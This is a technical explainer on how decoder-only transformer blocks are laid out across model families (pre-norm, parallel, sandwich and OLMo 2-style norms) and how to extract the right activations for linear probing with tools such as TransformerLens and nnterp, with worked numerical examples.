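# How the layers of decoder-only transformers are organised, and how to probe them

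## What a decoder-only transformer computes and what a probe reads

A decoder-only transformer is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary) and computes, at every position, the probability that each vocabulary token comes next. GPT-3, Llama, Qwen and Mistral all have this design. The network computes many intermediate vectors, called activations, between the tokens and the probabilities, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can copy them. Interpretability researchers try to determine what these vectors encode. One of their oldest tools is the linear probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the text from an activation, such as whether a statement is true. A probe's results depend on where in the computation the activation comes from.

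### From token to prediction

The model first looks up each token in the embedding matrix E, which has one row for each vocabulary token and d columns, where d is the width of the model. The token's row becomes its starting vector, x₀. Older designs added a second vector for the token's position. Most current models use rotary position embeddings instead. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that these act inside the attention mechanism and leave the starting vector unchanged. In such a model, the token "bank" has the same x₀ wherever it appears and whatever comes before it, so a probe on x₀ can use only the token's identity.

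From there the vector goes up through a stack of blocks (many papers say "layers"), each with two sublayers. The first, attention, is the only place where information moves from one token to another. It runs several heads in parallel. For token i, each head computes a weight Aᵢⱼ on every token j up to and including i, from the match between a "query" vector of token i and a "key" vector of token j. The weights sum to one, and the head's output is

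headᵢ = Σ Aᵢⱼ · O V hⱼ, summed over all j ≤ i

where hⱼ is the normalised vector of token j and V and O are learned matrices. The outputs of all heads add up to the attention output.

The second sublayer, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), handles each token by itself. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, take Llama as their reference design because Qwen, Mistral and other open models borrowed so much from it. There the formula is

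MLP(h) = D (SiLU(G h) ⊙ (P h))

with three learned matrices D, G and P, a smooth non-linear function SiLU, and ⊙ for multiplication coordinate by coordinate. The middle of the MLP is typically three or four times as wide as its ends.

Whatever a sublayer computes, its output has d coordinates again, and the model adds it to the vector that was already there. With F for either sublayer and Norm for a normalisation, one step is

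x′ = x + F(Norm(x))

This is the pre-norm arrangement, and the running vector x is the residual stream. The normalisation touches only the copy that goes into F; the stream itself carries on unnormalised. (Some model families put the normalisation elsewhere, which changes the formula.) Writing the rule out for n sublayers gives

xₙ = x₀ + F₁(Norm(x₀)) + F₂(Norm(x₁)) + … + Fₙ(Norm(xₙ₋₁))

so the last vector is the embedding plus the sum of all sublayer outputs. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 blocks and a width of 4,096, according to *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026). Its final vector at each token is then a sum of 65 vectors: one embedding, 32 attention outputs and 32 MLP outputs. Sun and colleagues count every sublayer as a block of its own and list 64 blocks for Llama 3 8B, which is worth knowing before copying a block number out of one paper and into another's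 code.

The sum is exact, but its later terms depend on the earlier ones. F₂ takes x₁ as input, and x₁ already contains the output of F₁. Removing an early attention output therefore generally changes the later terms too.

At the top the model normalises xₙ once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix U, which has one row per vocabulary token:

logits = U · Norm(xₙ)

A token's logit is the dot product of its row of U with the normalised vector. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum.

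### The stream as a shared channel

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the vocabulary that much of the interpretability literature now uses for this additive view. It describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Each sublayer "reads" from the stream through a linear map and "writes" to it by adding a vector, which stays available to all later sublayers unless one of them cancels it.

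They do not present the idea as new, and they name earlier work with the same algebra. Their experiments cover only models with at most two layers and no MLPs, and their mathematics mostly leaves out normalisation, so this is limited evidence for claims about how computation is organised in large models. The sum above still holds for a pre-norm model of any size, because it is the update rule written out.

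Many signals also have to share the stream's coordinates. A single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has coordinates, so by Elhage and colleagues' count, the first 25 layers of a 50-layer model have a hundred times as many neurons as the stream has coordinates. No coordinate has a meaning by design, because rotating the stream, and every matrix that touches it to match, leaves the model's outputs unchanged (normalisation aside). This is why researchers probe the stream for directions and seldom for single coordinates.

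### What normalisation throws away

LayerNorm, which *Layer Normalization* (2016) introduced, uses the mean μ and the standard deviation s of a vector's d coordinates:

μ = (1/d) Σ xᵢ and s = √((1/d) Σ (xᵢ − μ)²)

LayerNorm(x)ᵢ = gᵢ · (xᵢ − μ) / s + bᵢ

The gain g and the bias b are learned, with one value per coordinate. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed a cheaper version that skips the mean:

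RMS(x) = √((1/d) Σ xᵢ²)

RMSNorm(x)ᵢ = gᵢ · xᵢ / RMS(x)

It also has no learned bias, as *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) notes. In both cases, implementations add a tiny constant under the square root to avoid dividing by zero.

Before applying its gain, RMSNorm rescales a vector to length √d without changing its direction. This discards the original length: doubling every coordinate also doubles the RMS, so the output stays the same. LayerNorm discards the mean as well as the length, so adding 5 to every coordinate changes the output of RMSNorm but not that of LayerNorm. If the mean is already zero, the two agree exactly, apart from the bias.

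Zhang and Sennrich suspected that subtracting the mean contributed little to LayerNorm's success, and their experiments support this. RMSNorm, which omits this step and is used in Llama, did about as well as LayerNorm on tasks from machine translation to image classification. It also cut running time by 7% to 64%, depending on the model.

### A worked example in four dimensions

Our example model has d = 4, a single block, RMSNorm with every gain at 1, and a vocabulary of two tokens, A and B. We assume the values of the two sublayer outputs below.

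| Vector | Value | RMS |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding x₀ | (1, −1, 1, 1) | 1 |
| Attention output | (1, 0, −1, 1) | 0.87 |
| Stream after attention, x₁ | (2, −1, 0, 2) | 1.5 |
| MLP output | (2, −1, 2, −1) | 1.58 |
| Stream after the MLP, x₂ | (4, −2, 2, 1) | 2.5 |
| After the final RMSNorm | (1.6, −0.8, 0.8, 0.4) | 1 |

The embedding already has an RMS of 1, so it goes into attention unchanged. The attention output cancels the embedding's third coordinate, a small case of the deletion that Elhage and colleagues describe. The MLP takes in x₁ divided by its RMS of 1.5, which is (1.33, −0.67, 0, 1.33), and the model adds the MLP's output to x₁ itself. The squares of the final vector's coordinates sum to 16 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 25, so their mean is 6.25 and the vector's RMS is 2.5.

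Let the row of U for token A be (1, 0, 1, 0) and the row for B be (0, −1, 0, 1). The logit of A is 1.6 + 0.8 = 2.4 and the logit of B is 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2. Since e^2.4 = 11.02 and e^1.2 = 3.32, A has probability 11.02 / (11.02 + 3.32) = 0.77 and B has probability 0.23.

Explanations of the additive view often drop the final norm. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) writes the logits as the last stream vector times the unembedding, and Zhang and colleagues say in a footnote that they omit normalisation for clarity. This is harmless for building intuition but gives the wrong numbers. In this example, the logits would be 6 and 3, and A's probability would be 0.95. The kind of norm also matters. LayerNorm would subtract the mean, 1.25, then divide by 2.165, which gives logits of (2.75 + 0.75) / 2.165 = 1.62 for A and (3.25 − 0.25) / 2.165 = 1.39 for B, and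 a probability of 0.56 for A.

*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) traces two methods back to the additive view, and both can be applied to these figures. A lens applies the final norm and the unembedding to the residual stream at an earlier point. On x₁ it gives logits of 1.33 for A and 2.0 for B, so B is still ahead before the MLP. An attribution method divides a logit among the terms of the sum. It assigns 0.8 of A's 2.4 logit to the embedding, none to attention and 1.6 to the MLP.

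### The linear probe and its accuracy

Both of those methods give their results in vocabulary tokens, because they go through U. For other properties researchers train a probe. They run the model over many texts, copy out the activation h at one chosen site each time, and attach a label y to every text. For a yes-or-no label the probe is

p(y = 1 | h) = sigmoid(w · h + b), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

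with one weight in w for each coordinate of h and a single bias b. Training adjusts w and b to fit the labels and leaves the model alone. On the final stream vector of the example, (4, −2, 2, 1), a probe with w = (1, 0, 0, −1) and b = −2 would return sigmoid(4 − 1 − 2) = sigmoid(1) = 0.73. With more than two classes the formula becomes softmax(W h + b), the form that Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, used on image classifiers. They compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network.

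Accuracy on texts outside the training set measures how well a flat boundary, the points where w · h + b = 0, separates the classes at that site. This is a different thing from how much information the site holds. A later layer works only from what earlier layers pass on, so it cannot contain anything about the input that they lacked. Yet when Alain and Bengio probed the image network ResNet-50 for the class of the picture, the error fell almost steadily with depth, from 0.94 after the first residual addition to 0.31 after the last. The early layers had the information in a form that a linear classifier could not use. (In a transformer this argument applies to all the token vectors of a layer taken together. One token's vector can gain information on the way up, because attention brings it in from other tokens.)

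*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) argues that a simple linear classifier must work even on a deep non-linear network. The model's own attention and unembedding matrices extract information from the residual stream through linear maps, and a feature that such a map can decode must lie in a fixed subspace. However, the paper's definition of a feature already requires that a linear map can recover it, so the theorem cannot settle which properties a model stores that way.

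Their experiment is small but more informative. They trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97 and replaced the linear unembedding with an MLP. The model reached about 95% validation accuracy, while a linear probe on the same hidden states reached only about 20%. Under some random seeds the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and in those runs the probe succeeded too. A low probe score can therefore mean that the information is present but a linear probe can't extract it.

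High scores also need careful interpretation. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) asks whether a probe score of 87.8 is high or low. The answer depends on the score a probe could reach without using anything the model has learned. Alain and Bengio found that the layers of an untrained digit-recognition network, with random weights, reduced probe error from 8% to 2%. One remedy that Belinkov reviews, from Hewitt and Liang, is to train a second probe on randomly assigned labels, which it can only memorise, and report the difference between the two accuracies. Linear probes tend to do well on this measure and non-linear ones badly.

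Another remedy is to measure how well a classifier predicts from an obvious surface clue alone. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) does this for a probe that predicts, from the last token of a programming task, whether the code the model will write will pass its tests. The probe reaches an AUC of 0.881 (the chance that it ranks a random success above a random failure; guessing gives 0.5). Prompt length alone reaches 0.657, so a good part of the probe's improvement over guessing can be achieved without looking inside the model.

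Even a well-controlled probe score doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a classifier by Bürger and colleagues tells true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B. It concludes that the model "is determining the truth of a statement" by the middle of its processing, which is a stronger claim than the accuracy supports. Belinkov points out that researchers train the probe separately, after the model is finished, and that its success shows a correlation between activation and label. He cites work in which probes recovered a property that was useless for the task the model had learned.

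Probe accuracy also doesn't show which direction the model uses. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, two sets of directions, built in different ways, sorted a model's medical errors into three types with 51.2% and 51.5% accuracy, against about 35% for a random control, even though the directions were very different. Finding out which set, if either, the model uses requires changing the activation and checking whether the output changes.

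## How the block layout differs between model families

GPT-2, Llama and Qwen3 use the pre-norm rule x′ = x + F(Norm(x)). Other families normalise at a different point, or run attention and the MLP in parallel. The stream after attention in block 10 is therefore a different kind of vector to probe in Llama than in OLMo 2, and it doesn't exist in GPT-J, where attention and the MLP run in parallel.

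In the formulas below, x is one token's stream vector as it enters a block, y is the vector between the two sublayers, and x′ is the vector leaving the block. Attn also uses the vectors of earlier tokens, which the formulas omit. Norms with different numbers have separate gains.

### Pre-norm blocks, in sequence and in parallel

GPT-2 and Llama run the two sublayers one after the other:

y = x + Attn(Norm₁(x))

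x′ = y + MLP(Norm₂(y))

The stream is the plain sum already described, and nothing in the layout resets its norm. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) calls such a stream unbounded and reports that its norm grew sharply at the deepest sites in GPT-2.

GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021, normalises once per block and gives the same vector to both sublayers:

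h = Norm(x)

x′ = x + Attn(h) + MLP(h)

This is still a plain sum without a length limit. But the MLP works on the block's input, so it can't use what the same block's attention brings in from other tokens. That information reaches an MLP only one block later. There is also no y to probe. Vigneaux and colleagues trained a probe after every change to the stream, which gave them 26 sites in GPT-2's 12 blocks (24 sublayers, plus the token embedding with and without its position vector) but only 29 in GPT-J's 28 blocks. The Pythia models, which appear in many interpretability papers, are also parallel, but each of their sublayers has its own norm.

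Parallel blocks have become rare, but Cohere still uses them in Command A+, a 218-billion-parameter model from May 2026. According to Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a catalogue of open-weight models, Cohere reports that parallel blocks give similar quality to sequential ones and better throughput.

### Post-norm

The original transformer of 2017 normalised after the addition, and BERT kept this arrangement:

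y = Norm₁(x + Attn(x))

x′ = Norm₂(y + MLP(y))

Each norm here rescales everything already in the stream, including the embedding and all earlier outputs, so the last vector is no longer a plain sum of sublayer outputs. Writing it as a sum requires multiplying each term by the scale factors of all later norms, which differ from token to token. But the stream vector's length is bounded, because every step ends with a vector of standard size, apart from the learned gain and bias. The next sublayer receives the stream itself, which is already normalised.

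This layout is rare among current decoder-only families. Many people call OLMo 2 "post-norm", but its norms are in a different place.

### Normalising what a sublayer writes

OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, normalises each sublayer's output just before adding it:

y = x + Norm₁(Attn(x))

x′ = y + Norm₂(MLP(y))

The stream is a plain sum again, but the terms are normalised outputs, which limits its growth. With RMSNorm and gains of 1, every term has an RMS of 1, so a model with 32 blocks, and therefore 64 sublayer outputs, can add at most 64 to the RMS of the embedding, and only if all the outputs point in the same direction. If they were all perpendicular, their sum would have an RMS of 8. Learned gains change these numbers but still limit the size of each term, whereas the size of a pre-norm sublayer's output is limited only by its matrices.

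OLMo 2's sublayers take the residual stream as input without normalising it first. Its attention matrices have no biases, so doubling the length of a token's stream vector also doubles the length of its value vectors (the V hⱼ in the attention formula). At equal attention weight, the token then contributes twice as much to the attention output. In a pre-norm model, the input norm removes this difference before attention.

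Gemma 2 and 3, from Google, normalise on both sides of each sublayer, which people call sandwich norm:

y = x + Norm₂(Attn(Norm₁(x)))

x′ = y + Norm₄(MLP(Norm₃(y)))

In Gemma, each sublayer receives a normalised copy of the stream, as in Llama, and its output is normalised before being added back, which limits the size of each addition, as in OLMo 2. Raschka's catalogue shows this arrangement spreading in 2026 to Arcee's Trinity Large, Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B and Aleph Alpha's Kolibri-1, though he still calls it "unusual" on his card for Gemma 4. Sun and colleagues found that norm placement also affects massive activations.

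We can compare the layouts numerically using the earlier model with four coordinates, with embedding (1, −1, 1, 1), attention output (1, 0, −1, 1), RMSNorm everywhere and all gains at 1. We change only the layout and hold the attention output fixed.

| Layout | Stream after attention | What the MLP receives |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm, sequential | (2, −1, 0, 2) | (1.33, −0.67, 0, 1.33) |
| Pre-norm, parallel | no such stage | (1, −1, 1, 1) |
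| Post-norm | (1.33, −0.67, 0, 1.33) | (1.33, −0.67, 0, 1.33) |
| Outputs only (OLMo 2) | (2.15, −1, −0.15, 2.15) | (2.15, −1, −0.15, 2.15) |
| Sandwich norm | (2.15, −1, −0.15, 2.15) | (1.34, −0.62, −0.10, 1.34) |

In this example, sequential pre-norm and post-norm give the MLP the same vector, but pre-norm passes the raw sum up the stack, while post-norm passes the normalised sum. In the last two rows, the output norm scales the attention output from an RMS of 0.87 to 1, so the third coordinate, which would otherwise cancel exactly, slightly overshoots zero.

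### Finding the layout in a model's code

A model's configuration file lists its width, number of blocks, position settings and the small constant inside the norms, but usually not where the norms sit. Their placement is defined in the code, in the function that computes a block, often called `forward`. The layout depends on which vector this function saves as the residual, which it passes to the sublayer, and which it finally adds back.

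In vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, the attention half of an OLMo 2 block comes down to this:

```
residual = x
x = attention(x)
x = post_attention_layernorm(x)
x = x + residual
```

OLMo 2 passes x to attention without normalizing it, then normalizes the attention output before adding it to x, so h = x + Norm(Attention(x)). The MLP half follows the same pattern, and the model applies one final norm after the last block.

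Some comments in the same file contradict the code. The descriptions of the block and its attention part give the pre-norm formula that Llama uses, with the norm inside the call to attention. Only the description of the MLP matches the code.

Norm names can also mislead, because the same name can refer to different norms in different model families. In Llama-style code, `post_attention_layernorm` is the norm before the MLP, and it acts on the residual stream after the attention output has been added. In OLMo 2, the norm with this name acts on the attention output alone. TransformerLens, a library that gives interpretability researchers one interface to many models, maps the name `ln1` to this OLMo 2 norm, according to its documentation page *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures package*. So `ln1` comes after attention in OLMo 2 but before it in a pre-norm model such as GPT-2.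 In Apertus, the two pre-norms are called `attention_layernorm` and `feedforward_layernorm`, which avoids the confusion.

The layout can also differ between models in the same family. The first OLMo is a pre-norm model whose LayerNorm has no learned parameters. OLMoE, the family's mixture-of-experts model, is pre-norm with RMSNorm. Hugging Face's *OLMo2* page lists three changes from the first version, one of which is moving the norm from before the sublayers to after them. TransformerLens describes OLMo 3 as identical to OLMo 2 except that some of its layers attend only to a sliding window of recent tokens.

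Secondary descriptions also contain mistakes. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery Changelog* records that he redrew his OLMo 2 diagram in May 2026 to place the norms more accurately. TransformerLens describes OLMo 2's normalisation of queries and keys as "per-head", but the vLLM code creates a single norm as wide as all the heads together. For details like this, the code that runs the released weights is better evidence than a description.

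A norm's stored weight is not always its gain. According to Modular's *GemmaRMSNorm*, the Gemma family's norm multiplies by 1 + weight, so a stored weight of 0 means a gain of 1. Gemma 4 seems to have dropped this rule, though the evidence is indirect. It comes from *gemma-4-E2B-FlashNorm*, a version of the smallest Gemma 4 in which open-machine moved the gains of the input norms into the matrices that follow and stored ones in their place. open-machine reports that the standard Hugging Face code still computes the same function as before. Under the 1 + weight rule, the stored ones would have doubled those norms' outputs.

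### Position encoding

GPT-2 learned one vector pᵢ for each position i in the text and adds it at the bottom of the stack:

x₀ = E[token] + pᵢ

Position is then part of the stream from the start, and a linear probe for it can succeed before the first block has done anything. Raschka, in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, describes the general move since then to rotary embeddings. These rotate the query of token i and the key of token j, pair of coordinates by pair of coordinates, through angles proportional to i and j. With Rᵢ for the rotation at position i, the match between the two is

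(Rᵢ q) · (Rⱼ k) = q · (Rⱼ₋ᵢ k)

so only the distance between the tokens counts. Llama leaves the value vectors unrotated, but position still influences the stream, because it changes the attention weights and with them the mixture of values that attention writes. A probe that finds position information in a middle layer of Llama has therefore found something that the blocks computed.

Current models often encode position differently in different layers. Gemma 3 uses one rotary setting in its sliding-window layers and another in its full-attention layers. OLMo 3 stretches its rotary angles for long texts only in its full-attention layers. Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B uses rotary embeddings in its sliding-window layers and no position encoding in its full-attention layers. None of these methods adds a term to the residual stream, but they can make neighbouring layers differ in how directly they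 use word order, which may explain a jump in probe score between them.

### Scaled embeddings and other extra factors

The Gemma models up to Gemma 3 multiply the embedding by the square root of the width before the first block:

x₀ = √d · E[token]

At a width of 2,304, the factor is 48. It barely affects the first attention sublayer, whose input norm divides it out again. But it remains in the residual stream, so the sublayers add their outputs to a vector 48 times as long as the stored row. Whether the embedding dominates the early layers depends on how large the trained rows are. Anyone comparing a row of the stored embedding matrix with the stream must first multiply the row by the factor. In the vLLM code for OLMo 2, the looked-up row goes straight into block 1 without any such factor.

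Some 2026 models add further terms and weights to the sum that makes up the residual stream. The two smallest Gemma 4 models, E2B and E4B, have per-layer embeddings, which Raschka describes as small token vectors specific to each layer. In these models, the embedding, attention outputs and MLP outputs alone don't add up to the full stream. Meta's Muse Spark Open has learned residual gates, and IBM's Granite 4.1 has its own fixed scaling factors. For models like these, one should check numerically that the supposed terms sum to the stream before interpreting any of them.

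### Normalising queries and keys

Many recent models put an extra RMSNorm on the queries and keys inside attention, after the projections and before the rotation. With m for the number of coordinates in one head, the score that goes into the softmax becomes

scoreᵢⱼ = (Rᵢ Norm(qᵢ)) · (Rⱼ Norm(kⱼ)) / √m

Normalising queries and keys is meant to stabilise training. Qwen3 normalises each head separately. If the gains are 1, each query and key then has length √m, where m is the number of coordinates per head, and rotation doesn't change that length. No attention score can therefore exceed √m, which is 11.3 for heads of 128 coordinates. OLMo 2 normalises all heads together, which is a looser constraint. With 32 heads of 128 coordinates and gains of 1, it fixes only the total length of the 4,096 query coordinates and of the 4,096 key coordinates, at 64 each. If one head took up the whole length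 of both, its score could reach 64 · 64 / 11.3 = 362.

The benefit of query-key norm is less clear than its popularity suggests. Raschka reproduces a comparison from the OLMo 2 paper as the best experiment he could find. It shows fewer spikes in the training loss, but OLMo 2 also changed the placement of its block norms, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two changes. Cohere left query-key norm out of its small multilingual model Tiny Aya, and one of the developers told Raschka that it could interact badly with long texts.

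Query-key norm changes the attention weights but not the layout equations, because attention never writes queries or keys to the stream. With query-key norm, the length of the raw stream vector in OLMo 2 affects the value vectors but not the attention scores.

Gemma 4 normalises the values as well as the queries and keys. This changes what attention writes, because each head averages vectors of a standard length. It also makes part of the input norm redundant, because dividing a token's residual stream vector by its RMS scales the query, key and value by one common factor, which their own norms then remove. open-machine tested this on the Gemma 4 family by cancelling the norm in front of attention at run time. No logit changed by more than 0.00068, which is about the same as the rounding error of 0.00056 it measured when it only moved the gains.

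### Mixture-of-experts MLPs

Most of the large open-weight models of 2026 replace the single MLP in many or all blocks with a set of smaller ones, called experts. For each token a router picks a few experts e and gives each a weight rₑ:

MoE(h) = Σ rₑ · MLPₑ(h), summed over the chosen experts

The mixture-of-experts version of Qwen3 picks 8 of 128 experts for each token. Some models add a shared expert that processes every token. With or without a shared expert, the result is one vector of d coordinates, which the model adds to the residual stream in the same place as an ordinary MLP output. The stream therefore has as many terms as it would with ordinary MLPs, and a probe on it needs no adjustment.

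Inside the MLP, the values available to a probe depend on the type of block. In Llama, neuron 500 of block 10 has a value for every token, but a neuron in a mixture-of-experts block has one only for the tokens that the router sends to its expert. A few designs also process the experts' outputs before adding them up. Muse Spark Open, for example, has a residual stream of 8,192 coordinates, runs its experts at a width of 4,096 and normalises each expert's output before combining them all.

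### The families side by side

In the table, "shared" means that both sublayers use one normalised input, and "global" layers attend to the whole text. The rows from Trinity Large down rest mainly on Raschka's catalogue, a secondary source. He marks parallel blocks explicitly, so unmarked models in these rows are listed as sequential. A dash means that neither the catalogue nor the documentation named above gives that detail.

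| Model | Normaliser | Placement | Order | Position encoding | Query-key norm | Embedding scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | LayerNorm | pre-norm | sequential | learned, added to the stream | none | none |
| GPT-J | LayerNorm | pre-norm, shared | parallel | rotary | none | none |
| Llama 3 | RMSNorm | pre-norm | sequential | rotary | none | none |
| Qwen3 | RMSNorm | pre-norm | sequential | rotary | per head | none |
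| Gemma 3 | RMSNorm (gain is 1 + weight) | sandwich | sequential | rotary, two settings | per head | √d |
| Gemma 4 | RMSNorm | sandwich | sequential | rotary, with a variant in global layers | per head, values too | — |
| OLMo 2 and 3 | RMSNorm | outputs only | sequential | rotary | across all heads | none |
| gpt-oss | RMSNorm | pre-norm | sequential | rotary | none | none |
| Trinity Large | — | sandwich | sequential | rotary in some layers, none in others | yes | — |
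| Muse Glimmer 30B | — | sandwich | sequential | rotary in local layers, none in global ones | yes, without gains | — |
| Kolibri-1 | RMSNorm | sandwich | sequential | rotary in local layers, none in global ones | yes | — |
| Tiny Aya | LayerNorm, no bias | pre-norm, shared | parallel | rotary in some layers, none in others | none | — |

The table omits several of the best-known releases of 2026 because no single row would describe them. DeepSeek V4 carries several parallel streams, and Kimi K3 replaces the ordinary running sum with what its developers call Block Attention Residuals. Qwen3.8 27B replaces standard attention with a different mechanism in three out of four layers. For GLM-5.2 and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, Raschka's catalogue describes the attention mechanism in detail but not where the norms are placed, so anyone probing these two models has to start from the block's `forward` function.

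## Extracting the intended activation

Once a researcher knows a model's layout, they need to copy out the right vector. Mistakes at this stage rarely cause an error message. Stream vectors, attention outputs and MLP outputs all have d coordinates, so a probe will train on the wrong one and still return an accuracy.

### The sites in one block

The table covers a sequential pre-norm block, with x, y and x′ as before. The names come from TransformerLens, which numbers blocks from 0, and i is the block number.

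| Site | Formula | Name in TransformerLens | What a probe there tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stream before attention | x | `blocks.i.hook_in` | what the embedding and all earlier blocks have made linearly readable |
| Stream between the sublayers | y | `blocks.i.ln2.hook_in` | whether this block's attention improves on that |
| Stream after the MLP | x′ | `blocks.i.hook_out` | whether the MLP improves on it further |
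| Attention output | Attn(Norm₁(x)) | `blocks.i.attn.hook_out` | what this attention sublayer writes |
| MLP output | MLP(Norm₂(y)) | `blocks.i.mlp.hook_out` | what this MLP writes |
| Attention's normalised input | Norm₁(x) | `blocks.i.ln1.hook_out` | what attention has to work with |
| MLP's normalised input | Norm₂(y) | `blocks.i.ln2.hook_out` | what the MLP has to work with |

A probe can score well on the residual stream by using information written by any sublayer up to that point. Finding out which sublayer wrote the information requires probing the sublayers' outputs, and even then a sublayer may only be repeating what the stream already contained.

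The stream after block 4 is also the stream before block 5, so each sequential block adds two new stream sites. Including the embedding, a model with n sequential blocks has 2n + 1 sites, or 65 for 32 blocks. A parallel block adds only one site, so a model with n parallel blocks has n + 1, or 33 for 32 blocks. The Phi models are parallel too, according to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.block module*.

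In OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, "attention output" can mean either of two vectors, because these models normalise the attention module's output before adding it to the residual stream. In the four-coordinate example, the module returns (1, 0, −1, 1), but the model adds (1.15, 0, −1.15, 1.15) to the stream. The second vector is the one to use when studying what reaches later layers.

### One interface for many models

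PyTorch, the software in which most of these models run, lets a user attach a function, called a hook, to any module. The hook can copy the module's output or replace it. Finding the right module is difficult because its name differs between models. For example, the list of blocks is `model.transformer.h` in GPT-2 and `model.model.layers` in Llama (Dumas, 2025, *nnterp*).

Earlier versions of TransformerLens solved this by rewriting every model in one common form. Each new architecture then needed its own implementation, and any difference from the original was a possible bug, as Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, explains. The version he released in April 2026 has a new component, TransformerBridge, that keeps Hugging Face's implementation and puts an adapter around it. The adapter maps the original modules to common names. Larson counts 48 supported architectures, and a test suite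 compares each adapter's outputs with those of the Hugging Face model. Copying the stream after block 5 takes two lines:

```
bridge = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("openai-community/gpt2")
logits, cache = bridge.run_with_cache(text, names_filter="blocks.5.hook_out")
```

The filter reduces memory use. In a model with 32 blocks and a width of 4,096, storing all 65 stream sites as 32-bit numbers takes about 1 MB per token, while storing one site takes 16 KB.

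nnsight, another library, also runs the original Hugging Face model, but it leaves the module names as they are. Dumas wrote nnterp as a thin layer on top of it, so that `layers_output[5]` means the same thing in GPT-2, Llama and Gemma. His interface covers the inputs and outputs of blocks, attention modules and MLPs. It has no name for y, so a user has to compute it, in a pre-norm model as `layers_input[i] + attentions_output[i]`. In a sandwich-norm model that sum is wrong, because the attention module's output hasn't yet passed its second norm.

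Tools that wrap the original code can break when that code changes. In version 4.54 of Hugging Face's Transformers library, the blocks of Llama and Qwen began to return a tensor (an array of numbers) instead of a tuple with the tensor as its first item. Dumas reports that this caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. The tensor has one axis each for texts, tokens and coordinates, and older code used `output[0]` to get it out of the tuple. Applied to the tensor, `output[0]` selects the first text and drops that axis. If the code then takes `[:, -1]` to get the last token, it gets the last coordinate of every token instead. The code raises no error until something checks the shape, which nnterp does whenever it loads a model. According to Dumas, this check caught the change on the first day.

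### Exceptions to the common names

TransformerLens' documentation defines `hook_resid_mid`, the library's older name for y, as two different activations. The page on the block module defines it as the input of `ln2`, which is y in a pre-norm model. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists it as another name for `attn.hook_out`, which is the attention output alone. In the four-coordinate example, the first definition gives (2, −1, 0, 2) and the second gives (1, 0, −1, 1). The block page is more likely to be right because it documents the code directly, but the subtraction test described below shows which definition applies in any model.

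The input to attention has a similar problem. On a bridge with default settings, `attn.hook_in` reads the attention module's input, which is already normalised in a pre-norm model. The library's compatibility mode reproduces the older versions' names and, by default, their changes to the weights. In this mode, `hook_attn_in`, `hook_q_input`, `hook_k_input` and `hook_v_input` read the stream before the norm, according to TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode*. `hook_mlp_in` does the same for the MLP, but only if the user switches it on.

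The same page documents two exceptions:

- In OLMo 2 and BERT-style models, these names read the stream after attention, because the norms are elsewhere in the block. Comparing `hook_attn_in` between Llama and OLMo 2 therefore compares different stages of the computation.
- In DeepSeek V2, V3 and R1, the separate query, key and value inputs don't exist. These models compress the query to a smaller vector, normalise it and expand it again, while keys and values share one compressed projection. No single point in the code is "the input that becomes the key". The stream sites and the sublayer outputs are still there.

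Models that carry a stack of residual streams also need care. In AltUp, for example, `hook_in` returns the whole stack and `hook_resid_pre` returns only the active stream, according to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.altup_block module*. In an ordinary model, both names return the same tensor.

The documentation is also inconsistent about when the older names work. The TransformerLens migration guide describes them as available on any bridge, but the compatibility page says they are available only after the user turns on compatibility mode. New code can avoid the issue by using `hook_in` and `hook_out`, which Larson recommends anyway because version 4.0 may drop the older names.

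### Indices in a 32-block model

Many people skip these libraries and ask Hugging Face's own code for the stream, with the option `output_hidden_states=True`. It returns a tuple with the embedding output followed by one tensor per block, according to Hugging Face's *Model outputs*. In the forum thread *Embeddings from llama2*, a user gets 33 tensors with 4,096 coordinates per token, which fits the 32 blocks of the default Llama configuration. The extra tensor shifts every index by one against the block numbers:

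| Entry | Site | TransformerLens | nnterp |
|---|---|---|---|
| `hidden_states[0]` | embedding, entering block 0 | `blocks.0.hook_in` | `layers_input[0]` |
| `hidden_states[1]` | stream after block 0 | `blocks.0.hook_out` | `layers_output[0]` |
| `hidden_states[16]` | stream after block 15 | `blocks.15.hook_out` | `layers_output[15]` |
| `hidden_states[17]` | stream after block 16 | `blocks.16.hook_out` | `layers_output[16]` |
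| `hidden_states[31]` | stream after block 30 | `blocks.30.hook_out` | `layers_output[30]` |
| `hidden_states[32]` | stream after block 31, possibly after the final norm | `blocks.31.hook_out`, if not normalised | `layers_output[31]`, if not normalised |

"Layer 16" in a paper can therefore mean entry 16 or entry 17 of the tuple. The tuple also omits y in every block, so it covers at most 33 of the 65 stream sites in a sequential model.

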